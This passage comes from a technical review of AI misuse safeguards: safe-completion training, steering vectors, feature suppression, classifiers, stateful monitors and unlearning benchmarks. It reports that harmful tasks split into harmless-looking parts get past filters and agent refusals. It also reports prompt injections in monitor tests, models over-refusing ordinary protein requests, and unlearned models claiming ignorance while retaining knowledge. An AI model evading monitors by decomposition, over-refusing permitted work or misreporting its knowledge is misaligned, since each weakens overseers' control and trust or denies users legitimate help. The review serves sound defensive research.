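The result is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. On Mistral, the cybersecurity vector was most similar to the safety prompts, while the safety vector overlapped with every other subject. This pattern matches the refusal rates fairly well, since removing cybersecurity refusals mainly affected safety, and removing safety refusals affected nearly every subject.

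The exception is toxicity, where Mistral's refusals fell only from 100.0% to 96.5% despite the overlap. The analysis covers only two target subjects and one layer, and the direction in which prompts on a subject vary most may not represent the subject itself. Mushtaq and colleagues acknowledge that their technique is simple. It could help developers decide which other subjects to check first, but it is too early to use it to rule out side effects.

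### Judging the answer instead of the request

Yuan and colleagues changed the unit that training acts on. Their method, *safe-completion*, rewards a model for the content of its answer and not for correctly deciding whether to refuse. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer without operational details, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. It then writes its own replies, each of which earns the reward

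r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. Useful alternatives count toward helpfulness even if the model doesn't do what the user asked.

With invented scores, a detailed answer to a dangerous question (h = 1, s = 0) would earn 0. A bare refusal (h = 0.1, s = 1) would earn 0.1, a general explanation (h = 0.6, s = 1) would earn 0.6, and a more detailed answer that slightly violates the policy (h = 0.9, s = 0.8) would earn 0.72. Extra helpfulness can therefore make up for a minor violation, but not for one severe enough that s = 0.

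OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behavior. Under the old version, models had to refuse anything that too closely resembled a request for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, they are supposed to consider whether the answer would make harm materially easier, so they can give a broad overview of car thieves' methods. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, withheld the figures requested in the pyrotechnic question but suggested consulting professional standards and the manufacturer's data.

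Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and had a model grade the replies. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on prompts with unclear intent and left it about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 on malicious ones.

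The remaining failures were also less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful 30% of the time.

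In the automatic grading, helpfulness on malicious prompts improved most, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of this gain comes from the scale, which scores a bare refusal lowest and a refusal with safety advice higher. The controlled model also became slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behavior, although Yuan and colleagues think these additional failures were probably minor.

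Safe-completion training is an improvement when specific details make an answer dangerous, because the model can leave them out however the user phrases the question. It does much less about Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing email, which contains nothing unsafe to leave out. It also evaluates each answer separately, so a user might still combine several acceptable answers into a harmful procedure.

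OpenAI's models still over-refuse. GPT-5.5, a successor to GPT-5, refused 57.9% of the requests about ordinary human proteins in Weidener and colleagues' test, though filters may account for some of these refusals. Refusal rates are also a poor measure of safe-completion because they count partial answers the same as full ones, even if the model left out the dangerous part. In the same test, about 16% of all replies helped with part of the task but left out something substantial.

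## Steering vectors and feature suppression

A developer can use steering to make a model refuse more or flatter less in one conversation without affecting the next. But they first have to find a direction in the activations that matches the behavior they are worried about.

### How to make a steering vector

The usual recipe starts with questions that have two possible answers, one of which shows the behavior. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, followed it for 40 sets of questions about a model's traits and attitudes. The model reads each question twice, once with each answer filled in, and the researcher records the activation at the answer in one layer. The steering vector s is the average difference between the two activations:

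s = (1/N) · Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Here N is the number of questions, aᵢ⁺ is the activation for the answer that shows the behavior, and aᵢ⁻ is the activation for the other answer. When the model receives a new question, the developer adds λs to the activation at the same layer. λ is a multiplier like α in the earlier formula, so a negative value should weaken the behavior.

The recipe assumes that the behavior corresponds to the same single direction for every input, and that the example pairs represent the behavior the developer cares about. Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from flattering people into bad investments, and builds the steering vector s from multiple-choice questions in which the flattering answer agrees with the user's politics. If the model represents political agreement differently from praise for a business plan, steering with s may have no effect on the flattery that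 leads to bad investments.

### Vectors that push the wrong way

Tan and colleagues measured a model's tendency toward a behavior as the score it gave the answer showing the behavior, minus the score it gave the other answer. They repeated this for seven values of λ between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a line to the results. The slope is the *steerability*. For example, if the difference in scores rises from −2 at λ = −1 to 4 at λ = 1, the steerability is 3. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

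In tests on Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, the effect of a steering vector varied widely from one question to the next. For several sets of questions, the vector pushed the model's answers in the wrong direction almost half the time. An average can hide this: if a vector has a slope of 3 on 60 questions and −2 on another 40, the average is 1, which looks like a modest success even though the vector made the model worse on 40% of the questions.

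Some of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues had randomized which answer was labeled A or B, but the vectors still worked better when the answer showing the behavior had a particular letter, such as B in a set about accepting correction and A in a set about self-awareness. This bias and a similar one between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation in some sets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

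They also added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Behaviors that had been easy to steer mostly remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. But steering became weaker on average, and for several concepts it failed to carry over to the new prompts. Steering tended to carry over better when the unsteered model behaved similarly with the original and new prompts, though this relationship was weak. This is a drawback for safety because a developer usually wants steering to make a model do something it would not otherwise do.

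Many behaviors could hardly be steered at all. Tan and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the researchers treated as a single behavior what the model represents as several. The set of questions would then be built around the wrong unit, and averaging would mix the directions of different behaviors.

### When the examples disagree

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, posted online in February 2026, Braun (2025) looked for the cause of the unreliability in the activation differences that are averaged to make a steering vector. Braun made vectors for 36 behaviors from 250 question pairs each and tested them on 500 other questions, again with Llama 2 7B. Steering moved about a third of the answers in the wrong direction, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviors.

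Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and two questions gave the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Each has a length of about 3.2, and their average, (3, 0), has a length of 3. If the differences were (1, 3) and (1, −3), each would be just as long as before, but the average would be (1, 0), with a length of only 1. Most of what the two examples contributed would have canceled out. Braun measured this cancellation with the ratio

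M = average length of the differences / length of s

which is always at least 1. It is about 1.05 for the first pair and 3.2 for the second. For the most steerable behaviors in the experiment it was close to 2, and for the least steerable it was above 4.

If all the differences for a behavior were equally long, their average cosine similarity to s would be 1/M. A ratio of 2 would then mean an angle of roughly 60 degrees between a typical difference and s, and a ratio of 4 would mean about 75 degrees. Two random directions in a space this large are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so 60 degrees is substantial agreement, but it is far from the single shared direction that the recipe assumes. Behaviors with better agreement had larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way.

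Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, some with explicit instructions or sample answers. No kind was clearly best, and the same behaviors remained hard to steer, even though vectors for the same behavior could point in very different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. The vectors' results matched much less closely on individual questions than on average, so two vectors for one behavior can look equally good overall and fail on different questions.

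Llama 2 dates from 2023, but newer models show the same pattern. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on 38 data sets. The correlation between steerability and the agreement of the examples with their vector ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, depending on the model. A signal-to-noise ratio did slightly better overall:

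SNR = ‖s‖² / (variance of the a⁺ activations + variance of the a⁻ activations)

The ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76 across all models. In artificial data where Bhattarai and Alhanai knew the true direction, the ratio also closely tracked how well the recipe recovered that direction. They acknowledge that these are correlations and that they tested only multiple-choice questions.

A developer can use such measures to discard a bad vector before deploying it. A good score means that the examples are consistent with one another, but not that they represent the threat. The questions about politics might be perfectly consistent and still have little to do with investments.

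A failed steering attempt is also weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that are present in a model's activations but whose directions have little influence on which words the model outputs. Steering along those directions had no effect.

### Suppressing a single feature

Sparse autoencoders, which Rathi and Radford used to find medical tokens, offer a finer unit than the average of a set of examples. An autoencoder turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths:

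a(h) = σ(Wh + b)

The autoencoder learns W and b in training, and σ sets weak or negative values to zero. According to *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), only hundreds of features are active at a time, out of tens of thousands or more. Each feature f also has a direction d_f. Multiplying every direction by the strength of its feature and adding up the results gives approximately the original activation. To suppress one feature, a researcher subtracts its share:

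h′ = h − a_f(h) · d_f

This amounts to steering with a strength that depends on the input, since nothing changes when the feature is inactive. But the autoencoder's reconstruction is never perfect, and editing features can't change what it leaves out.

In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Gemma models by suppressing sparse autoencoder features. Setting the biology features to zero was ineffective, so they had to use negative values. Intervening on several features at once could unlearn several topics, but the side effects were at least as large as those of the unlearning method RMU. Setting a feature to a negative value also adds something that was not in the original activation, so the result is harder to describe as removal.

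*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) tested language production and comprehension separately in Gemma 3. Suppressing a single French-specific feature stopped the model from producing French but left its comprehension of French and its general reasoning intact. The paper concludes that such interventions change a model's output without changing its underlying knowledge.

Whether suppressing a feature is enough depends on the threat. If a company wants a customer service chatbot to stop replying in French, suppressing the feature for French output is enough. If it wants to stop people from using the model to read stolen French letters, suppression doesn't help, because the model can still understand the letters and explain them in English. A test that counted French sentences in the output would give a perfect score in both cases.

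The experiment only partly separates the model's propensity to write French from its capability. Intact comprehension shows that the model still has much of its knowledge of French, but doesn't prove that it could still write French if prompted strongly enough, just as many people can read a language they can't write. A direct test would be to try to restore the suppressed ability. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) takes this approach to check whether unlearned features can be recovered inside a model.

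Language may also be unusually easy to steer. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) found that changing one feature at one layer could switch a model's output to another language with up to 90% success. A likely reason is that different layers do different things. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) describes middle layers that represent meaning largely independently of language, and later layers that turn it into words of a particular language. Changing a later layer could then block French output without affecting comprehension. Knowledge of software flaws is unlikely to be as easy to isolate, so a similar intervention in cybersecurity might block less of the targeted output or do more damage to the model's understanding.

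### Steering only on matching questions

Applying one vector to every input can damage unrelated answers. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) reported better results from editing features only on inputs that a classifier flagged as relevant. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to steering with a method called GUARD-IT.

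GUARD-IT first sorts the forget set into clusters of similar documents and computes an average activation for each, which avoids averaging topics that point in conflicting directions. When a user asks a question, a small separate model compares its meaning with the clusters. If nothing is similar enough, the question goes through the unmodified model. Otherwise, GUARD-IT averages the vectors of the matching clusters and removes the part they share with the retain set:

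v = p − (p · r / ‖r‖²) r

where p is the average for the matching clusters and r is the average activation for the retain set. It then subtracts a scaled version of v from the model's activation and stretches the result back to its original length. If the activation was (3, 4) and the scaled vector was (0, 4), subtraction would give (3, 0), and restoring the length of 5 would give (5, 0).

Much of the protection for other abilities comes from the check on each question, or *gate*. When Turani and colleagues applied a single vector to every input of their smallest Llama model, its score for retained abilities fell to zero, but with the gate the score stayed at its original level.

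Turani and colleagues then tried GUARD-IT on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, using Zephyr-7B, the model from the RMU experiments. Accuracy fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, while the MMLU average fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. RMU's published results were slightly worse on both measures. Since guessing would score 25%, GUARD-IT removed about 92% of the model's advantage over guessing. They saw this as a sign that the same mechanism can be used for both removing memorized text and "capability control".

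The result does show that steering can nearly eliminate correct answers to a set of technical questions while barely lowering the average score on other subjects. Steering also does more than make the model refuse to answer. In a separate test with TOFU's fictional authors, Turani and colleagues kept the gate but replaced the steering with an instruction to decline. With the instruction, the model still gave the forgotten answers a high probability, whereas GUARD-IT lowered that probability much further.

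Getting from there to control of a capability is a much bigger step. The cybersecurity test measured one use of the knowledge, choosing among four answers. In the French experiment, researchers tested a second use of the same knowledge and found it intact. If they had measured only production, they could have concluded that the model no longer knew French. A comparable test here would have the steered model explain a piece of code or repair a flaw in it. Choosing an answer is closer to comprehension than to production, though, so GUARD-IT may well interfere with more than the model's output. The multiple-choice test can't show how much more. Zephyr-7B also started at 43%, so it probably had little hacking ability to lose.

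The gate adds its own mismatch because it selects questions that resemble the forget set. Someone who asks about ordinary programming while preparing an attack may never trigger it. Even in the test with invented authors, where the topic was explicit, the gate responded to only 86% of the relevant questions, and to 74% when they used the wording of common jailbreaks. It responded to 1% of unrelated questions. Harmless questions close to the topic are a harder test, and the MMLU average can hide worse answers to them, as it did with RMU.

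Turani and colleagues state that the forgotten content stays in the parameters and that anyone who removes the stored vectors gets the original model back. They recommend the method for company-hosted models, where users can't remove the vectors. Suppression could be enough for these models if it covered every use that matters.

### One intervention tested in several units

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested a single intervention much more broadly. They had Claude Opus 5 write roughly 18,000 stories and advice conversations based on Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out principles for its models. They trained one small add-on to an open model with these texts, and a second with similar texts about careful work that left out the ethical content. They then subtracted the second add-on from the first to get the *constitutional adapter*.

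The subtraction addresses a weakness of ordinary steering vectors, which include anything that happens to differ between the two sets of examples. Here both sets of texts share a format and style, so subtracting should cancel much of the influence of those features. Training on the control texts alone did make the model easier to misuse.

Some adapters change parameters slightly, while others steer with a variable strength:

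h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · v

Training sets w, b and v, so the model's own activation determines how strongly the vector applies at each token, and α scales the whole effect. Lowet and Kurzeja compared both kinds with written safety instructions and with an ordinary *refusal vector*, the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts. These are the main results for Qwen3.5-4B:

| Test | Written instructions | Refusal vector | Constitutional adapter |
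|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful message | helped | helped about as much | helped about as much |
| Harmful message in a long context | became worse than no instructions | still helped | still helped |
| Attack over several turns | helped little | less than a third of the adapter's gain | defense up about 30 points |
| Agent tempted to leak information | helped less | helped less | leaks almost eliminated |
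| Refusals of harmless requests | somewhat smaller increase | up 10–18 points | up 10–18 points |

A developer who tested only single messages would have seen little reason to prefer the adapter to written instructions, which are far easier to produce. The adapter's advantage appeared when the test covered a whole conversation. The broader tests also showed that the adapters hardly changed performance in general knowledge and mathematics, but reduced it in coding and tool use, and made the model refuse harmless requests more often.

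The steering adapters' directions were at right angles to the refusal vector, which suggests that following a set of principles involves more than refusing. It also casts doubt on using any single direction to represent safety. The adapters could be useful to a company that wants a graded response, because it can raise α for a suspicious conversation without ending it, though doing so also increases refusals.

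The tested models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the effects in three other model families were somewhat smaller and less consistent. The unchanged knowledge scores suggest that the adapters change which requests a model complies with but leave most of its knowledge intact. That may be enough when a harmful goal becomes apparent during a conversation. But every multi-turn attack took place within one conversation, and the tests did not cover a task split across separate conversations.

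## Filters that read one message when the task spans many

A message filter can judge only the text it is given. This works well when the text contains a harmful request or a harmful answer, but much less well when it contains one ordinary-looking part of a longer task.

### From a written policy to a threshold

The developer first writes a policy on what to block and what to allow. Anthropic calls this policy a constitution, but it is separate from the one that sets out principles for Claude. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly restricted group under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

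The developer then divides the policy into categories and has a language model write examples for each. *HaloGuard 1.0* has 46 policies, 29 for harmful content and 17 for harmless content, with 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, the developers also generated harmless prompts on the same topic, with similar vocabulary but a different purpose, such as journalism or defensive security. Without these pairs, a classifier could learn to react to alarming words, as models did after representation misdirection. The full set has about 1.26 million prompts.

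A classifier typically gives each message a score, and the filter blocks messages that score above a *threshold*. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones. Averaged over seven public tests, the smaller version of HaloGuard 1.0 flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones, though its developers attribute most of the apparent misses to wrong labels in the tests. These tests score each prompt separately, so they can't measure how the filter would handle a harmful task made up of harmless prompts.

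### Judging an answer together with its request

Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers checked requests and answers separately. They reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and made Claude refuse another 0.38% of harmless queries. Further testing found answers that were recognizable as harmful only when read with the request, so a classifier that receives only the answer can't detect them.

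Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the request classifier with an exchange classifier. It assesses the request first, then keeps reassessing the answer in the context of the conversation while the model is still writing. This cost 50% more computing than the older system, so they added a cheaper first stage. In the production version, a linear probe scores every exchange using activations that the model has already computed. If the probe's score is high enough, as it was for about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

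z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

With invented scores of 2 from the probe and −3 from the classifier, z would be 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a threshold of 0, the exchange would go through, even though the probe alone would have blocked it.

Testers then looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as high-risk if it got more than five answers that were at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model.

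| System | Attempts | High-risk methods found | Normal traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Exchange classifier, two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Production version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Testers found only two methods in 226,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the older system's rate, but with counts this small the difference could be luck. Across all three newer systems, they found eight in 993,000 attempts, when the older rate would have given 19. This is better evidence of an improvement, although the questions and the testers' rewards also changed.

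Each of the eight questions was harmful in itself, so the tests show how hard it is to get a harmful request past the filter, but not what happens when someone spreads a harmful task over requests that are each harmless.

A developer can also catch the harmless-looking parts of a dangerous task by blocking their whole subject. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that diverted almost all biology queries to a less capable model, Opus 5. It later announced a rewritten policy and a retrained classifier, which reduced these diversions by about 85% (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The new classifier still diverts dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, which in August 2026 left the model unusable for professional biology research. A filter this broad could interrupt a dangerous project even if no single request looks malicious. But it also catches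 harmless requests by design, and it works only if the parts of the task stay within a recognizable subject.

### Six ordinary messages

Suppose a harmful task takes six messages, and a filter can't distinguish any of them from ordinary ones. If the filter flags 1% of ordinary messages, the probability that it flags at least one of the six is

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06

or about 6%. If the developer lowers the threshold until the filter flags 10% of ordinary messages, the probability rises to 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, but the filter then flags a tenth of everyone's ordinary messages. At 0.05%, the share of traffic that Anthropic's production version refused, it would be only 0.3%.

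The formula assumes that the filter's decisions on the six messages are independent. One person's messages often share a subject and a style, so a filter that flags one is more likely to flag another. In the extreme case, it flags either all six or none, and the probability of flagging at least one falls from 6% to 1%. If the filter never flagged more than one of the six, the probability would be exactly 6%, so independence is close to the best case. With a flag rate of 10% per message, the probability can range from 10% to 60%.

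Someone who sends six ordinary messages also has a 47% chance of triggering a flag, so a flag is no evidence that the sender is dangerous. Blocking one message stops the task only if the user can't complete it without that part. To be more useful, a filter has to detect some difference between the task's six messages and ordinary ones, or read the six together.

### Agents that receive a task in parts

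In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether such differences are detectable. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks for agents, in categories such as data theft, financial crime and tampering with records. The agents work in a test environment with real software, including databases and file storage. Each task comes in a whole version and a version split into three to nine parts, averaging six. In the split version, the agent starts each part with an empty conversation history, but its earlier changes to files and databases remain.

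Three filters, including Llama Guard 4, labeled about 97% of the parts harmless when given each part alone. A filter that flagged 3% of parts independently would flag at least one of six parts about 17% of the time. HaloGuard's smaller version flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts in its own tests. Those tests used a different filter and different prompts, but the comparison suggests that many of the flags on the parts could have been false alarms.

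The agents themselves also rarely refused once the tasks were split. Six of the seven, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the whole tasks but refused at least one part in only 5.5% to 16.6% of the split tasks. For a task with six parts decided independently, this would mean refusing about 1% to 3% of parts. The six agents fully completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks but 42.7% to 68.3% of the split ones.

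Agents usually failed split tasks because they made mistakes using the software. Refusals accounted for 2.8% to 32.1% of the failures, depending on the agent. Relying on software mistakes for safety is risky because agents are likely to make fewer of them as they improve. However, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer split tasks than two smaller models from the same companies, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking.

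The tasks were built to divide into harmless-looking parts, so the results don't show how many real harmful tasks can be divided this way. But they do show that an agent can refuse nearly all of a set of harmful tasks and still complete about half of them in pieces.

### Keeping a record of each user

Real cases have followed this pattern. In January 2025, a person who had used ChatGPT while planning an attack detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. One of the questions they had asked it was whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to argue that a defense has to be *stateful*, meaning that it keeps a record of earlier messages and uses it to judge new ones.

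Their Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses measure how much a protected model helps across separate conversations, and how well a defender can detect this. The first quantity is uplift:

uplift = success rate with the strong model's help − success rate of a weak model alone

Measuring this required questions that a weak model couldn't answer, a safety-trained model would refuse, and capable models without such restrictions could answer. Of 4,800 generated questions, only about 1% passed every check, including 50 on biology. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly, mainly because it refused. When each question was spread over separate queries, the success rate was 50.6% in the most effective test.

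The detection metric is *AUC*, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Llama Guard 3 reached 0.60 on single messages from the split tasks, and 0.76 after further training on examples of them. On jailbreak prompts, the corresponding figures were 0.71 and 0.89.

Brown and colleagues then judged users instead of messages. For each user, they kept a *buffer* of the 30 messages that looked most suspicious individually, out of histories of 10 to 400 messages. A window of the most recent messages would be simpler, but it may lose the relevant ones when the history is long. When a new message arrives, a language model reads the buffer and decides whether the user is pursuing something harmful. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. With the smaller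 Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the buffer is of limited use without a model that can interpret it.

The buffer also has some of the weakness of single-message filters. It stores messages that look suspicious on their own, so it is most likely to miss the parts of a task that look most ordinary. In Brown and colleagues' tests, every classifier produced considerably more false alarms as the share of harmful messages in a user's history fell.

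These false alarms do more harm than those of a message filter. In this design, the defender denies all further requests from a flagged user, whereas a message filter that makes an error withholds one answer. Researchers who study pathogens or look for security flaws seem especially exposed, since months of legitimate questions could form the pattern that the monitor detects.

In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a defense that searches past conversations for messages that might serve the same goal as the new one, then gives them all to a classifier. Ordinary search engines do this poorly because they look for similar content. Someone working on a harmless robotics project might ask separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration, and nothing in the wording connects the three questions. Liao and colleagues therefore trained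 a search model to match messages by purpose. It has only 22 million parameters, but it found related messages better than much larger general-purpose models did. The method still needs access to the earlier conversations, and a user's separate conversations may have nothing in common except the account.

### False alarms and timing

A monitor with a full record can still raise the alarm too often or at the wrong moment. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 agent transcripts. Some contain a harmful task that the user has split into parts, and others contain a *prompt injection*, in which the harmful instruction comes from something the agent reads, such as an email.

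The paper defines a *harm window* that opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the final goal. In one example, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a phishing email and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so an alarm at message 1 would be too early and one at message 71 too late.

These results are for four monitors based on Google's Gemma 4. The "harmful tasks caught" and "caught within the window" columns are measured with false alarms on at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

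| What the monitor reads and judges | Split tasks: AUC | Split tasks: caught | Split tasks: caught within the window | Injections: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only; its action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 |
| Everything so far; the intent of the tasks | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 |
| Everything so far; the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 |
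| Quotes extracted from everything so far | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 |

The monitor that read only one message did surprisingly well on split tasks, but it judged the agent's actions rather than the user's requests. A request may look harmless even when the resulting action, such as emailing someone's password to a stranger, clearly looks harmful. For agents, judging actions instead of requests may therefore catch some of what a single-message filter misses. This helps less with a chatbot that only answers questions, because its answers may look as ordinary as the questions.

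Judging the intent of the tasks did not work for prompt injections. In the harmless transcripts, the agent read the same kind of malicious instruction but ignored it, so a monitor that reacted to the text flagged harmless transcripts as well as harmful ones. No threshold brought its false alarm rate below 63%.

Most alarms outside the window came too early, often during preparatory steps. Pramod and colleagues also tested transcripts in which the agent refused as soon as it reached the first harmful step. With most of the models they tried, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts, so users would come under suspicion for requests the agent had already declined.

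A false-alarm limit of 10% would be far too high for a large service. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful. A monitor that catches 94.3% of them would find about 94, but if it also flagged 10% of the rest, it would flag almost 100,000 harmless conversations, more than 1,000 for every harmful one it caught. A developer could use such alarms to decide what to examine more closely, as Anthropic does with its probe, but not to ban people.

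The benchmark is also easier than real monitoring in some respects. One model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools. Pramod and colleagues caution that good scores are not evidence of robustness against someone trying to evade the monitor. Each split task also appears in a single transcript, so the monitor never has to find the parts in separate conversations.

### Who keeps the record

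Connecting separate conversations requires storing them, at least for a while. Many businesses had chosen *zero data retention*, under which an AI company keeps no prompts or answers after processing them. In June 2026, Anthropic began to require 30-day storage for its most capable models, even for these customers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that espionage and extortion campaigns may become visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records their access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

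CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that some customers objected and that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledged that the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers evaluate each interaction separately. It previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without exposing the content. Software still has to process the content to produce that signal, so the privacy gain comes from limiting who can read or keep the conversations.

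Anthropic has since changed its approach. Its announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, describes a system that lets customers store the record in their own cloud accounts. Automated monitors analyze a rolling window of traffic and send any alerts to the customer, whose staff review them. The system is due to become available in phases from the fall of 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers get zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. This leaves a temporary gap by Anthropic's own reasoning, because the announcement says that analyzing each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough.

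Letting customers review their own alerts makes sense for stolen passwords or a rogue employee, where the customer also wants to stop the misuse. It is a weaker safeguard if the organization itself is responsible, because the alert then goes to the people it is about. Better classifiers also can't make up for missing data. A 30-day record loses the early parts of a slower project, and a company can't monitor what the same person asked a competitor's model.

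## How tests in the wrong unit mislead

Developers often test a safeguard with the same material they used to build it. For the biology part of WMDP, Li and colleagues built the forget set from papers that the questions were also based on. O'Brien and colleagues then used the same papers for their blocklist, further training and open-book questions. If some dangerous knowledge doesn't appear in those papers, the filter could leave it in the training data and none of these tests would reveal it.

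Going from such a test to a claim about the threat takes an inference that the test itself can't check.

### Counting facts and concluding that a capability is gone

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, lists 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Li and colleagues first described the stages an attacker would go through in each field. Academics and technical consultants then wrote questions about what the attacker might need to know, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. Publishing the most dangerous information would have helped real attackers, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it, or forms one component of it.

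Li and colleagues claim that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of making a weapon. Even the first half of this claim holds only if the model scored badly because it didn't know the answers, and if the questions cover what the task requires.

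A single score also doesn't show which stage of an attack the missing knowledge belongs to, so it can rank two models wrongly, as the quiz did in the example of six facts and three steps. The questions are sorted into categories, so researchers could report a score for each, but they usually report one score for a whole field.

Answer length also skews scores on the biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Zephyr-7B scored only 31% after representation misdirection. If a model had no biology knowledge but tended to choose long answers, unlearning would therefore appear to have largely failed.

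They repaired the test in two ways. First, they had three other models choose answers without seeing the questions. Each model was right more than half the time, and all three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 expected from independent guessing. Removing those 405 left 868 "robust" questions. Second, they took the options out of the prompt. In this *cloze* format, the model reads only the question, and the tester checks which of the four answers the model gives the highest probability, after adjusting for length. The model can't compare the options, so questions with answers like "all of the above" no longer work. They dropped 197 such questions from the original set, leaving 1,076.

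The first repair probably removed some questions that test real knowledge, along with those that could be answered by shortcuts. One of the deleted questions asks what an enzyme does in the influenza virus, and only one of the four options describes the enzyme correctly. A model that knows some virology could choose that option without seeing the question or using a shortcut.

Both repairs make a correct answer better evidence that a model knows a fact, but the quiz still doesn't test whether the model can help with a task. Someone carrying out a long procedure has to choose between methods, notice when a step has gone wrong and work out why. A model could answer all 868 robust questions correctly without being able to help with any of that. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't directly evaluate dangerous capabilities in biology, which may also require interpreting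 images and using tools.

### Counting silence as ignorance

Testers who ask open questions have to decide how to count "I don't know". *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied nine unlearning methods to WMDP's biology material, using two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. One method trains the model to say it doesn't know. The model often gave that answer to open questions, but it still answered multiple-choice questions about the same knowledge with high accuracy.

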